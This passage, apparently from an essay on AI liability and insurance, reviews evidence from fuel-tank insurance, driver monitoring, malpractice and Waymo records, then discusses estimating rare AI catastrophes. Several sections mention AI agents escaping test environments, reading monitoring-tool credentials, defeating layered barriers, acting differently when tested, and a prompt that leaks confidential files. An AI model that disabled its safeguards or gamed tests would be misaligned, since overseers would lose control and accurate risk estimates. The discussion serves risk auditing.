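Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that the reform prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. They assume that without the reform, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's did. If it had instead fallen by the same percentage, it would have reached 3.50 leaks per 100 facilities, and the reform would still have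 prevented about 2,000 leaks.

About half of Michigan's improvement relative to Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. At those stations, the number of tanks more than 20 years old did not change in Michigan but rose by 31 percent in Illinois. The other half came from closures. Both states lost about the same share of their stations, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked more often, at 18 leaks a year per 100 active stations compared with 10 in Illinois.

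A process audit would probably have missed the difference between the states, because in all three, 91 to 95 percent of active tanks had the leak-detection equipment that federal law required. The public funds also required owners to meet federal technical standards. But an Environmental Protection Agency official told Yin and colleagues that administrators were reluctant to withhold money from owners who had not complied, because the pollution would then stay in the ground.

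The study has weaknesses. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Installation dates were missing for 53 percent of the tanks in Illinois, so the researchers had to estimate which were in use. Privately insured owners also had a reason to hide leaks, because a reported leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because the fine for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day, regulators checked the ground when a tank closed, and buyers normally tested a site before paying for it. Hidden AI incidents may be harder to detect, because leaked fuel stays in the soil but a developer may delete an AI agent's logs after 30 days.

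Fines alone might not have worked on these owners. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that small companies can escape fines by declaring bankruptcy, and that companies ignore orders to manage their risks. An insurer charges the owner before any leak, while the business still has money.

But owners in all three states in the Michigan study had insurance. The study shows that premiums based on risk work better than a flat fee, but it does not show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones, which is what Trout means by a net regulatory effect. Abraham and Schwarcz could accept all its findings and still say that the insurers only fixed a problem that insurance had created.

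### Drivers who agree to monitoring

Car insurers can now observe how policyholders drive. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a program in which a large American insurer invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and could beep when the driver did something that counted against them. Customers received a discount for joining, and a good record reduced their later premiums. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

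Careful drivers are more likely to accept such an offer, so comparing monitored drivers with others would exaggerate the effect of monitoring. Jin and Vasserman therefore compared the same drivers during and after monitoring, and subtracted any change over the same period among drivers who had never joined. In the first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers than similar unmonitored drivers. That gap shrank by about nine claims when monitoring ended, so the researchers attribute nine of the 14 to safer driving and the other five to safer drivers choosing to join. The average device ran for only 142 days, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that drivers would have about 30 percent fewer claims if they were monitored for the full six months.

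The improvement was temporary, like the drop in hospital death rates during the weeks of unannounced inspections. An annual audit of an AI company might also have only a brief effect, and continuous monitoring might have a longer one.

The insurer also learned more from the device than from accidents. The average customer made a liability claim about once in ten years, so a year without a claim revealed very little about how they drove. Drivers whose monitoring scores were one standard deviation worse than average made 29 percent more claims in the following six months, and accounting for past claims hardly changed that prediction. The insurer could charge for dangerous habits before they caused a crash because it had seen enough crashes among other customers to know which habits were dangerous.

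Typically only 10 to 20 percent of customers completed the program, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would have needed $93 to make up for the unpleasantness of monitoring. People who refused may also have been less able to improve, so compulsory monitoring might achieve less. Jin and Vasserman cannot separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that somebody is watching. Their model also predicts that the insurer would monitor less if it had to make the data public, because it would have less reason to collect them. Governments that want AI insurers to pool their data might likewise find that the insurers collect less.

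### Studies in which insurance reduced care

Without monitoring, insurance can make drivers more dangerous. Between 1970 and 1998 most American states made car insurance compulsory. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) used the different dates of these laws to study their effect on traffic deaths. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points. They estimate that each one-point reduction raised traffic deaths by about 2 percent, and attribute the increase to moral hazard among newly insured drivers.

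These numbers imply that the laws raised deaths by about 5 percent, but the researchers found no clear effect when they measured it directly. Their estimates were positive or negative depending on which years and enforcement rules they included. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more cautiously because they were now breaking the law, which offset some of the extra deaths. If so, the 2 percent figure is too low. But their method works best if the laws affected deaths only by persuading people to buy insurance, and under this explanation the laws also changed how uninsured people drove.

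Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which an injured driver's own insurer pays and the driver can sue only for more serious injuries. They estimate that limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. This is some of the better evidence that the threat of a lawsuit makes people careful, although earlier studies of no-fault laws had disagreed, with some finding more deaths, others no significant effect, and one fewer deaths. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states raised the minimum cover that drivers had to buy. Trout's theory predicts this, since a driver with a larger policy has less to lose.

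Studies of pollution insurance in China have found both harmful and beneficial effects. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared companies in places that adopted pollution liability insurance at different times, and found that insurance led companies to put less effort into treating polluted water. The effect was smaller in regions with strict supervision. *Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation* reports that a 2008 pilot program helped companies listed on the stock exchange become greener. The two papers measure different things, and a company could invest in cleaner products while spending less on treating its wastewater.

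Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied a rule in Shenzhen that required electroplating and circuit-board companies to buy insurance. They compared these companies with other industries and with a neighboring city without the rule. Recorded environmental violations fell by 0.48 per company per year, or 72 percent, which implies a fall from about 0.67 to 0.19. Only about half of the companies bought the required insurance, and those that did committed about 0.09 more violations a year than the rest, probably because insurance made them less careful.

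Insured and uninsured companies in Shenzhen both improved, which fits the idea that they expected violations to raise their future premiums. The prospect of premiums based on behavior seems to have made companies more careful, but being insured then seems to have undone some of that improvement. The researchers describe their evidence for the second effect as only suggestive. The violations are also only those that inspectors recorded, and inspectors can miss pollution.

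### Malpractice suits and patients

American medicine can help test whether liability reliably makes professionals safer, because doctors there have faced malpractice suits for generations. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues, examined 37 studies that compared doctors or hospitals facing different levels of legal risk, measured by malpractice premiums, limits on damages, the number of paid claims and similar figures. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with legal risk and five found limited evidence of one. Of 16 studies of obstetric care, nine found no association. None of the seven studies of hospital readmissions and avoidable admissions found an association.

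Most of these studies compared more liability with less, so they cannot show what would happen if patients could not sue at all. But they give little evidence that higher damages would make hospitals safer.

Doctors get only a weak signal from malpractice liability. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) matched hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and estimated that about 1.5 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. David Studdert and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 closed claims and found that cases took an average of five years from injury to resolution. Malpractice insurers have also tended to set premiums more by specialty and location than by a doctor's own record, so a careful surgeon often pays about as much as a careless one in the same city.

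| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, fuel tanks | Michigan, which switched to private insurance, with Illinois and Indiana, 1990–2003 | 1.53 fewer leaks a year per 100 facilities than Illinois's trend implied | One reform in one state |
| Jin and Vasserman, driver monitoring | The same drivers during and after monitoring, relative to unmonitored drivers | About 30% fewer claims while monitored | Volunteers only |
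| Cohen and Dehejia, car insurance | States before and after compulsory insurance and no-fault laws, 1970–98 | About 2% more deaths per one-point fall in uninsured drivers; about 6% more under no-fault laws | No clear direct effect of compulsory insurance |
| Chen and colleagues, pollution insurance | Chinese companies in places that adopted insurance at different times | Less effort to treat polluted water | Measures effort, not the harm from pollution |
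| Cassidy and colleagues, pollution insurance | Shenzhen industries that had to insure, with other industries and a neighboring city | 72% fewer violations, but more among insured companies than uninsured ones | Counts only recorded violations |
| Mello and colleagues, malpractice | 37 studies of different levels of legal risk | Mostly no association with quality of care | Few comparisons with no liability at all |

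### Why some payments changed conduct

None of these researchers tested why paying for harm makes firms safer in some industries and not in others, and the industries differ in many ways besides insurance. But the tank and monitored-driver cases share four features that malpractice mostly lacks.

At Michigan's early rate, a station had a leak about once in 15 years, so an insurer that relied on a station's own claims would have learned of the risk far too late. But the state as a whole had well over 1,000 leaks a year, enough for insurers to know that old steel tanks were the problem. They could then charge every owner for having one, including owners who had never had a leak.

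The cause of the harm was also fairly clear. Fuel in the ground below a gas station almost certainly came from its tanks or pipes, whereas a patient who gets worse after surgery often cannot tell whether the surgeon or the disease is to blame. Policyholders could also lower their premiums by changing something such as a tank or a driving habit, but a surgeon whose premium was set by specialty could lower it only by doing different work.

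Finally, the consequences arrived at different speeds. The owner of a new tank paid less at the next renewal and a driver heard a beep within seconds, while a malpractice case took years. The companies in Shenzhen seem to have reacted before higher premiums took effect, so a distant payment can still work if companies know what it will depend on. Weil assumes the same when he argues that developers would respond to damages they expect to pay.

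### Billing errors

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to send 50,000 invoices a month, and the agent overcharges one customer in 2,000 by $300. That makes 25 customers and $7,500 a month. Errors are frequent, and each can be traced to an invoice and a version of the agent. The company can add a program that compares invoices with contracts, and it can pay refunds within days. If all 25 customers complain, the company returns all the money and pays its staff, say, $100 per complaint to handle them. A program that costs $1,000 a month and catches 80 percent of the errors would prevent 20 complaints and save $2,000 in staff time. The company has good reason to buy it even without a court or an insurer.

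The incentive reverses if most customers do not notice. If only 10 of the 25 complain, the company refunds $3,000 and keeps $4,500 in overcharges. The same program would save it $2,400 in refunds and $800 in staff time, but the company would lose $6,000 in overcharges and pay $1,000 for the program. A company that cared only about this month's money would leave the error alone. Paying for harm corrects billing errors only if somebody looks for the customers who did not complain, so an auditor should compare invoices with contracts instead of reading the complaints log.

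### A defamatory answer

In 2023 the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit. Nearly two years later a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the answer, and Walters had not shown that it harmed him.

When a model defames someone, the cause is easy to establish if the user saves the answer. But a model can give a different answer to each person who asks, and the person it defames may never see any of them, so few victims sue, and the cases that reach court are slow. Even a successful claim might only lead the developer to block the plaintiff's name, which it can do cheaply but which protects nobody else. Training the model to check its sources before it accuses anybody of a crime would protect everyone, but the developer has a financial reason to do this only if it expects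 many more claims. An insurer could charge less for a model that checks sources, but many general liability insurers can now exclude defamation by generative AI from their policies, and those that do will have no reason to offer the discount.

### Harm to a vulnerable user

When a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the loss is severe but rare, and lawyers can argue for years about what caused it. The company can still change important features, including age checks, how the chatbot responds when someone mentions suicide, and whether it continues a romantic role-play with someone in distress.

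An insurer could charge for those features without waiting for deaths by monitoring chatbots as the car insurer monitored drivers. Conversations in which a user mentions suicide are much more common than deaths, and a company could count how often its chatbot ignored the warning, as the car insurer counted harsh braking. But the car insurer could compare braking with thousands of crashes, while no chatbot insurer has enough settled cases to check whether the conversations it marks as dangerous are the ones that lead to harm. It could reward companies whose chatbots recite a helpline number, whether or not that helps anybody. Monitoring would also require a person or program to read very private conversations. Companies with poor safeguards could refuse it, as most drivers did, unless the law or their insurers required it.

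### A breach through a shared model

Suppose 400 companies use the same developer's model to answer customers' questions. For years nobody makes a claim, so insurers learn nothing about the risk. Then an attacker discovers a message that makes the model reveal confidential files, and all 400 companies make claims in the same week. Investigators at each company also have to decide whether to blame the model or the access the company gave it.

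If 400 companies use the same AI model and a flaw in it costs each of them $50,000, the total loss is $20 million. A $1 million repair by the developer would be worth making, but no single customer would pay more than $50,000 for it. The customers cannot repair the model themselves, so raising their premiums would not fix it, though it might persuade some to switch developers. The developer has a reason to act if its contracts or the courts make it pay for its customers' losses. The same problem arises at franchised gas stations, where responsibility for a leak depends on the franchise agreement and on who owns the tank.

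Each company does control which files the model can open. An insurer could charge more for a system that can read every customer's records than for one that can read only the records of the customer it is talking to. The insurer could inspect these permissions without waiting for a breach, as easily as the tank insurers could look up a tank's age. The company could then change them before its next renewal.

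## What can be learned about catastrophes that have not happened?

Insurers could charge more for old steel fuel tanks because Michigan had well over 1,000 leaks a year. They have no such count for catastrophes on the scale that California's SB 53 describes, and judges and officials have no verdicts or reports on them. All three can still study how long AI systems have run without a catastrophe, failures that stopped short of one, and scenarios that experts invent.

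### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe every year, and that one year does not affect the next. As with an auditor's test tasks, the chance of n years without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest danger that a clean record leaves reasonably open, statisticians ask which p would have made such a record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The left side is roughly e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean years, the yearly chance of a catastrophe could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a single system would have to run for 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

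A clean record also gives little evidence of how far below the bound the true rate lies. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year has about a 90 percent chance of going 1,000 years without one. For a system with a 1 in 10 million chance each year, that figure is 99.99 percent. The second system is 1,000 times safer, but both would probably have clean records.

### Many copies, many versions

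A developer that runs 30,000 copies of its model can collect 30,000 system-years in one year, but the resulting bound on risk applies to each copy. If each copy has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the public should expect three catastrophes a year. One year without a catastrophe shows only that the whole fleet causes fewer than about three a year, regardless of how many copies it contains.

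The copies are not independent trials either. They share the same weights, so a message that makes one of them misbehave will probably work on the others. If a catastrophe depends on an attacker finding a message that works on every copy, a year in which nobody finds one counts as a single trial, however many copies were running. With n = 1, the equation above gives p = 0.95, so the record cannot rule out a yearly chance as high as 95 percent.

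Even programs written by different people can fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Copies of one AI model have much more in common than those 27 programs.

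Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, studied the general problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), mainly for software such as aircraft flight controls, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If engineers start with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and it then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. To give it an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, engineers would need to have watched it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

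Littlewood and Strigini also considered data from debugging, calculations based on a system's parts, and evidence of good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these sources would support stronger claims than testing alone, but could not establish a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. Their argument applies to process auditors as much as to testers, since nobody knows how many failures a good development process prevents.

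The record also loses value whenever the developer replaces the model. The invented company's agent handles 2.4 million tasks a year, split among 12 versions. If a year passes without a particular rare disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of 1 in 800,000 tasks for the 12 versions together, but only about 1 in 67,000 for the current version alone. The company may use the older months only if it can argue that its changes did not affect this danger, which is easier for a new menu than for a retrained model. Where this is uncertain, an actuary would give the old record less weight, as in the credibility formula for premiums.

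The argument from a clean record is weakest when the new model can do more than its predecessor. A model that could not write a working cyberattack would have caused no attacks, but that would be no evidence of how a successor that can write one will behave.

### Driverless cars

Cars are the easiest case for learning from outcomes. Companies know how far their vehicles have driven, human drivers provide a benchmark, and crashes are frequent enough to count. Even so, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND found in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that deaths are too rare for test driving to show much about safety. Crashes were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.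 The fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven almost the first of these distances, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 on its safety page. The table compares its record with the one expected for human drivers over the same distance. The expected figures for police-reportable crashes and injuries are calculated from the published reductions, and the figure for deaths uses Kalra and Paddock's national rate.

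| Outcome | Driverless miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 78 | 9 |
| Insurance claims for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 26 | 2 |
| Crashes that people would normally report to police | about 50 million | about 200 | 64 |
| Crashes with any injury | 271.3 million | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 271.3 million | about 58 | about 3 |
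| Deaths alone | 271.3 million | about 3 | not given separately |

The insurance figures come from Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), its latest claims comparison made with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The benchmark for human drivers draws on more than 500,000 claims. Liability claims are a useful measure because they usually follow crashes that somebody blames on the insured driver. Both injury claims against Waymo were still open, so it may owe nothing on them. Even if Waymo has to pay both, two claims would rule out, at the 95 percent level, an injury-claim rate much above a quarter of that for human drivers.

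The comparison has improved as mileage has grown. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the first Swiss Re study covered only 3.8 million miles. Waymo had no injury claims in that study, a 100 percent reduction, but human drivers would have had only about four. By the rule of three, a fleet up to three quarters as dangerous as human drivers could also have had no claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) adds that the study had to estimate how many miles the insured people drove.

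Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but an outside study had similar ones. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. According to Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because they had no mileage figures for its competitors. They also judged only 22 percent of the 736 crashes in the federal reports serious enough to compare with human crash records, so counting all of them would have made the cars look far worse than they were.

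These figures settle the question of common crashes on the streets where Waymo operates, but not the question of deaths. If no Waymo had ever been in a fatal crash, the upper bound on its death rate after 271.3 million miles would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national average for human drivers. However, in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. An analyst has to decide whether that crash belongs in Waymo's record, and counting just one death raises the bound to about 1.7.

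The national average isn't an ideal benchmark either, since it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that the cities where it operates get no appreciable snow.

Most people would still expect Waymo to cause fewer deaths, because it causes far fewer serious injuries and the two usually result from the same kinds of crash. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the same link holds for software, which can fail in ways that human drivers seldom do. In 2023 a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been passing stopped school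 buses. Thousands of cars ran that software, and all of them had the same fault.

Before deploying new software, Waymo decides whether it is ready using an internal safety case, which is a structured argument and the evidence for it. The crash record serves only as a later check on that procedure, even though driving is where outcome data are best.

### A $500 billion accident and a $50 billion company

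Rare catastrophes also weaken the incentives that liability creates. Suppose an AI developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. The other 90 percent of the expected harm falls on people who have no say in how the developer runs its laboratory.

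Suppose that a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would reduce the expected harm by $250 million a year but the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, so a developer that cared only about money would leave it out. Punitive damages in smaller cases, as Weil proposes, would have to add about $450 million a year to close the gap between the developer's expected loss and the expected harm. The expectation of a government rescue, which Trout calls charity hazard, would widen that gap.

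Compulsory insurance would help only up to the policy limit. Trout expects the market to fail above $500 million, which is 0.1 percent of the harm in this example. The $2 billion minimum he proposes is 0.4 percent.

The limits are low partly because an insurer needs access to enough money to pay the largest claim it covers. An insurer of 100,000 houses can predict its yearly claims closely, since fires in different towns are mostly independent. It can't average claims this way on a single policy against one enormous accident. If it sells $2 billion of cover against the 1-in-1,000 event, its expected claims are $2 million a year, but it needs access to the whole $2 billion in case the accident happens next week. If investors want 8 percent a year on that money, the premium comes to about $162 million. The safeguard that halves the chance of the accident would lower expected claims by only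 $1 million, so the developer would pay almost the same premium with or without it, unless the insurer also reduced its charge for capital. Insurers that use the same capital to back many unrelated risks can charge less, but AI accidents may be related because, as Trout and colleagues point out, three companies supply most of the underlying models.

Nuclear power has the same problem. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act combined the $60 million of cover that insurers were willing to sell with $500 million of government money, and capped liability at the total. That year a government study put the property damage from the worst conceivable accident at $7 billion, so victims could have collected about 8 percent of their losses. Most of the government's money has since been replaced by reactor operators' promise to contribute after an accident. Their roughly $15 billion would cover 3 percent of a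 $500 billion loss, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

That fund depends on having 95 reactors to share the cost. If six frontier developers each promised the same $158 million, they would raise less than $1 billion. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to promise about $2.5 billion.

Removing the cap does not solve the problem either. Japanese law made Tokyo Electric Power liable without limit for nuclear accidents but required only ¥120 billion of cover for each site. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster the state took control of the company, and by 2016 the government estimated the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times the required cover.

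### Insurers' record with catastrophes

Trout reviews how insurers have coped with four kinds of catastrophic risk. The table follows his account.

| Risk | What tested insurers | Had they modeled it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Six decades of reactor insurance | Yes | Profitable, with prices that roughly matched later estimates of the danger |
| Cyberattacks | WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, with about $60 million and $3 billion in insured losses | Yes | Claims were 32.4% of premiums that year, lower than before |
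| Pandemic, life insurance | COVID-19 | Yes | Insurers coped fairly well |
| Pandemic, business interruption and cyber insurance | COVID-19 | No | Heavy losses |
| Terrorism | The attacks of September 11, 2001, with $32.5 billion in insured losses | No | Insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply |

Trout concludes that insurers are good at pricing known unknowns (risks they recognize but cannot measure precisely, such as a reactor meltdown) but fail badly at unknown unknowns (risks they have not considered). Life insurers had long planned for epidemics, which kill their customers, but insurers of restaurants and factories had not planned for governments to close businesses for months. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled otherwise. Before 2001 American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, although earlier attacks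 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After the September 11 attacks, the price per dollar of cover at O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold.

The distinction is useful, but it is easier to apply after the event. The same virus was a known unknown in one department of an insurance company and an unknown unknown in another, so the label describes an insurer's model, not the danger itself. Developers, insurers and governments have already named some AI catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a power grid failure, which makes them known unknowns by Trout's definition. Cyber insurers also knew about pandemics in 2019, but they did not foresee that one would send millions of people home to work on insecure computers. Similarly, an insurer could list "AI-assisted attack" among its risks and still miss how such an attack would reach its policyholders.

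Critics can also question the good results. Cyber insurers lost heavily in 2020 and 2021, and Trout counts this as a failure to foresee the pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware from 2019, before the pandemic, which would mean insurers misjudged a danger in their own field. Trout also acknowledges that cyber and nuclear policies have limits and exclusions that protect insurers from the worst losses, so their profits show only that they priced the risk they agreed to bear.

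Insurers can make a disaster worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it set off a slowdown and insurers stopped selling cover, as they did for terrorism in 2001. Trout and colleagues recommend catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs, along with a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government support for the largest losses.

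### How the nuclear regulator measures a near miss

When catastrophes are too rare to count, analysts can study how close other events came to causing one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. A precursor is an event that would have led to reactor core damage if certain other things had also gone wrong.

The process begins when operators report specified problems, which they must do within 60 days. Analysts discard most of the reports as minor. For the rest, they use a model of the particular plant, which sets out each sequence of failures that could end in core damage and the equipment that should interrupt it. They enter whatever broke as failed, give everything else its ordinary chance of failing, and calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if the probability is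 at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Operators can comment on serious cases before the commission publishes its results. The commission also uses the results to look for trends.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is out of order. The other generator fails 1 time in 50, and a steam-driven pump that could still cool the core fails 1 time in 20. The probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000, so the event is a significant precursor even if power returns and nobody is hurt. With both generators available, the probability would be 1 in 50,000.

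Adding up such probabilities gives an estimate of how often accidents should happen. The program's first major report covered 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents in every 1,000 years of reactor operation. The insurers' implied figure of one in 400 years falls within that range, while the government's 1975 estimate was far below the range. The nuclear industry's own institute reviewed the same events but disagreed about the model, and argued that the true figure was much lower.

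The method can use evidence that the rule of three leaves out. Reactor pumps and generators start thousands of times, so analysts know fairly well how often each one fails. They only have to calculate the probability of the combination that nobody has seen. But the answer depends on whether the parts fail independently. If the first generator in the example failed because of contaminated fuel, the second probably has the same fuel. If the second generator's chance of failing was really 1 in 5, the probability of core damage was 1 in 100, and the event was ten times as serious as the first calculation suggested.

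### Near misses that reassure people

A near miss helps only if people treat it as a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his colleagues to send other plants clearer instructions, but they had not done so when the same sequence occurred at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

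Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a manager whose spacecraft project had cut some corners. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had escaped a serious problem only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission had failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through such storms were more willing to drive on, even though everyone had been given the same probability of disaster. The near misses seem to have made that probability feel less dangerous.

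In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious when they learned how nearly a disaster had happened, and less cautious when they learned only that it had not. A report that an agent "left its test environment and was contained" may therefore reassure readers, whereas naming the one remaining barrier may worry them. These experiments used short hypothetical cases, so they don't show how often experienced engineers make the same mistake. But OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the June alert, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

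### Texas City

Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the injury rate had reassured managers, but the refinery also had warnings relevant to the risk of an explosion. On the day of the accident, workers overfilled a tower during a start-up while a faulty gauge showed the liquid level falling. Hot liquid escaped into the open air through a tall vent, instead of going to a flare that would have burned it safely. It formed a vapor cloud and exploded. All 15 people who died were working in or near temporary trailers parked close to the unit.

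The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. But flammable vapor had escaped from the same vent system at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. Most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high liquid levels, and BP had not investigated them as near misses.

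An analyst who knew how the explosion could happen would have picked out those start-ups at once because, unlike a sprained ankle, they involved several of the steps that led to the accident.

The same question applies to the invented company's deleted files. If the number fell from 240 to 24 a year because the agent stopped confusing folders, the company's insurer and customers would have reason to be pleased, but the drop would not show that its agents had become less likely to break into another company's network.

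### Auditing the model that makes the connection

Anyone who claims that a small AI failure points to a larger danger needs a causal model, meaning an account of the steps between them and of what might stop each step. Suppose an agent escapes an isolated test, and the developer has three barriers left against serious harm: software that should raise an alarm, access controls that should keep the agent away from important systems, and staff who should shut it down. If each barrier fails independently 1 time in 100, all three fail together 1 time in a million.

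In the July attack, agents could read the credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. An agent that has beaten one barrier may be able to weaken the others. If three barriers each fail 1 time in 100 independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If the other two fail half the time once the first has failed, the chance is 1 in 400. An escape past the first barrier is 2,500 times more likely to get past the other two in the second case, but the incident report would be identical.

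Unlike a reactor pump, an AI agent might look for ways to disable the safeguards around it. It may also behave differently when it detects a test, so failure rates from tests can mislead. The developer usually models its own barriers, and it has a reason to assume that they fail independently. An auditor who accepts the developer's estimate of 1 in a million has not verified the risk.

To check the model itself, she can ask whether the barriers share passwords, software or staff, and have testers attack the second barrier after the first has already failed. She can also compare the model with events frequent enough to count. If the developer says its alarm misses 1 escape in 100, and testers stage 500 escapes, the alarm should miss about 5. If it misses 40, the estimate for the whole sequence is wrong too. Finally, she can check whether the developer revised the model after each incident,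 including incidents at other companies. None of the reporting laws requires companies to disclose near misses in general, so she may have to get much of this information from the developer.

### Estimating losses from invented disasters

A causal model covers only the paths that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of them. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It calls for institutions to move events steadily from the third group into the second, because people who rely on history tend to assume that the worst past event is the worst possible one. Trout thinks programs of this kind are promising, which fits his finding that insurers do badly with risks they have never considered.

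Trout and colleagues suggest that the US Treasury could commission AI scenarios through its terrorism insurance program, modeled on an exercise it already sets for insurers. One scenario in that exercise put a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive cesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but the details let each insurer look up which buildings and employees it covered in the affected area.

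Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and a separate group of underwriters estimate its yearly probability and cost. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it. The organizers would combine the underwriters' figures with losses from real events, publish both the story and the estimate, and start again with a new story.

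If the underwriters expect λ such events a year and an average loss of ξ, the scenario adds λξ to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who does not speculate, and has only a probability π of thinking of the scenario, underestimates the loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. For example, if a $500 billion loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and π is 0.2, she allows for an average of $100 million a year instead of $500 million.

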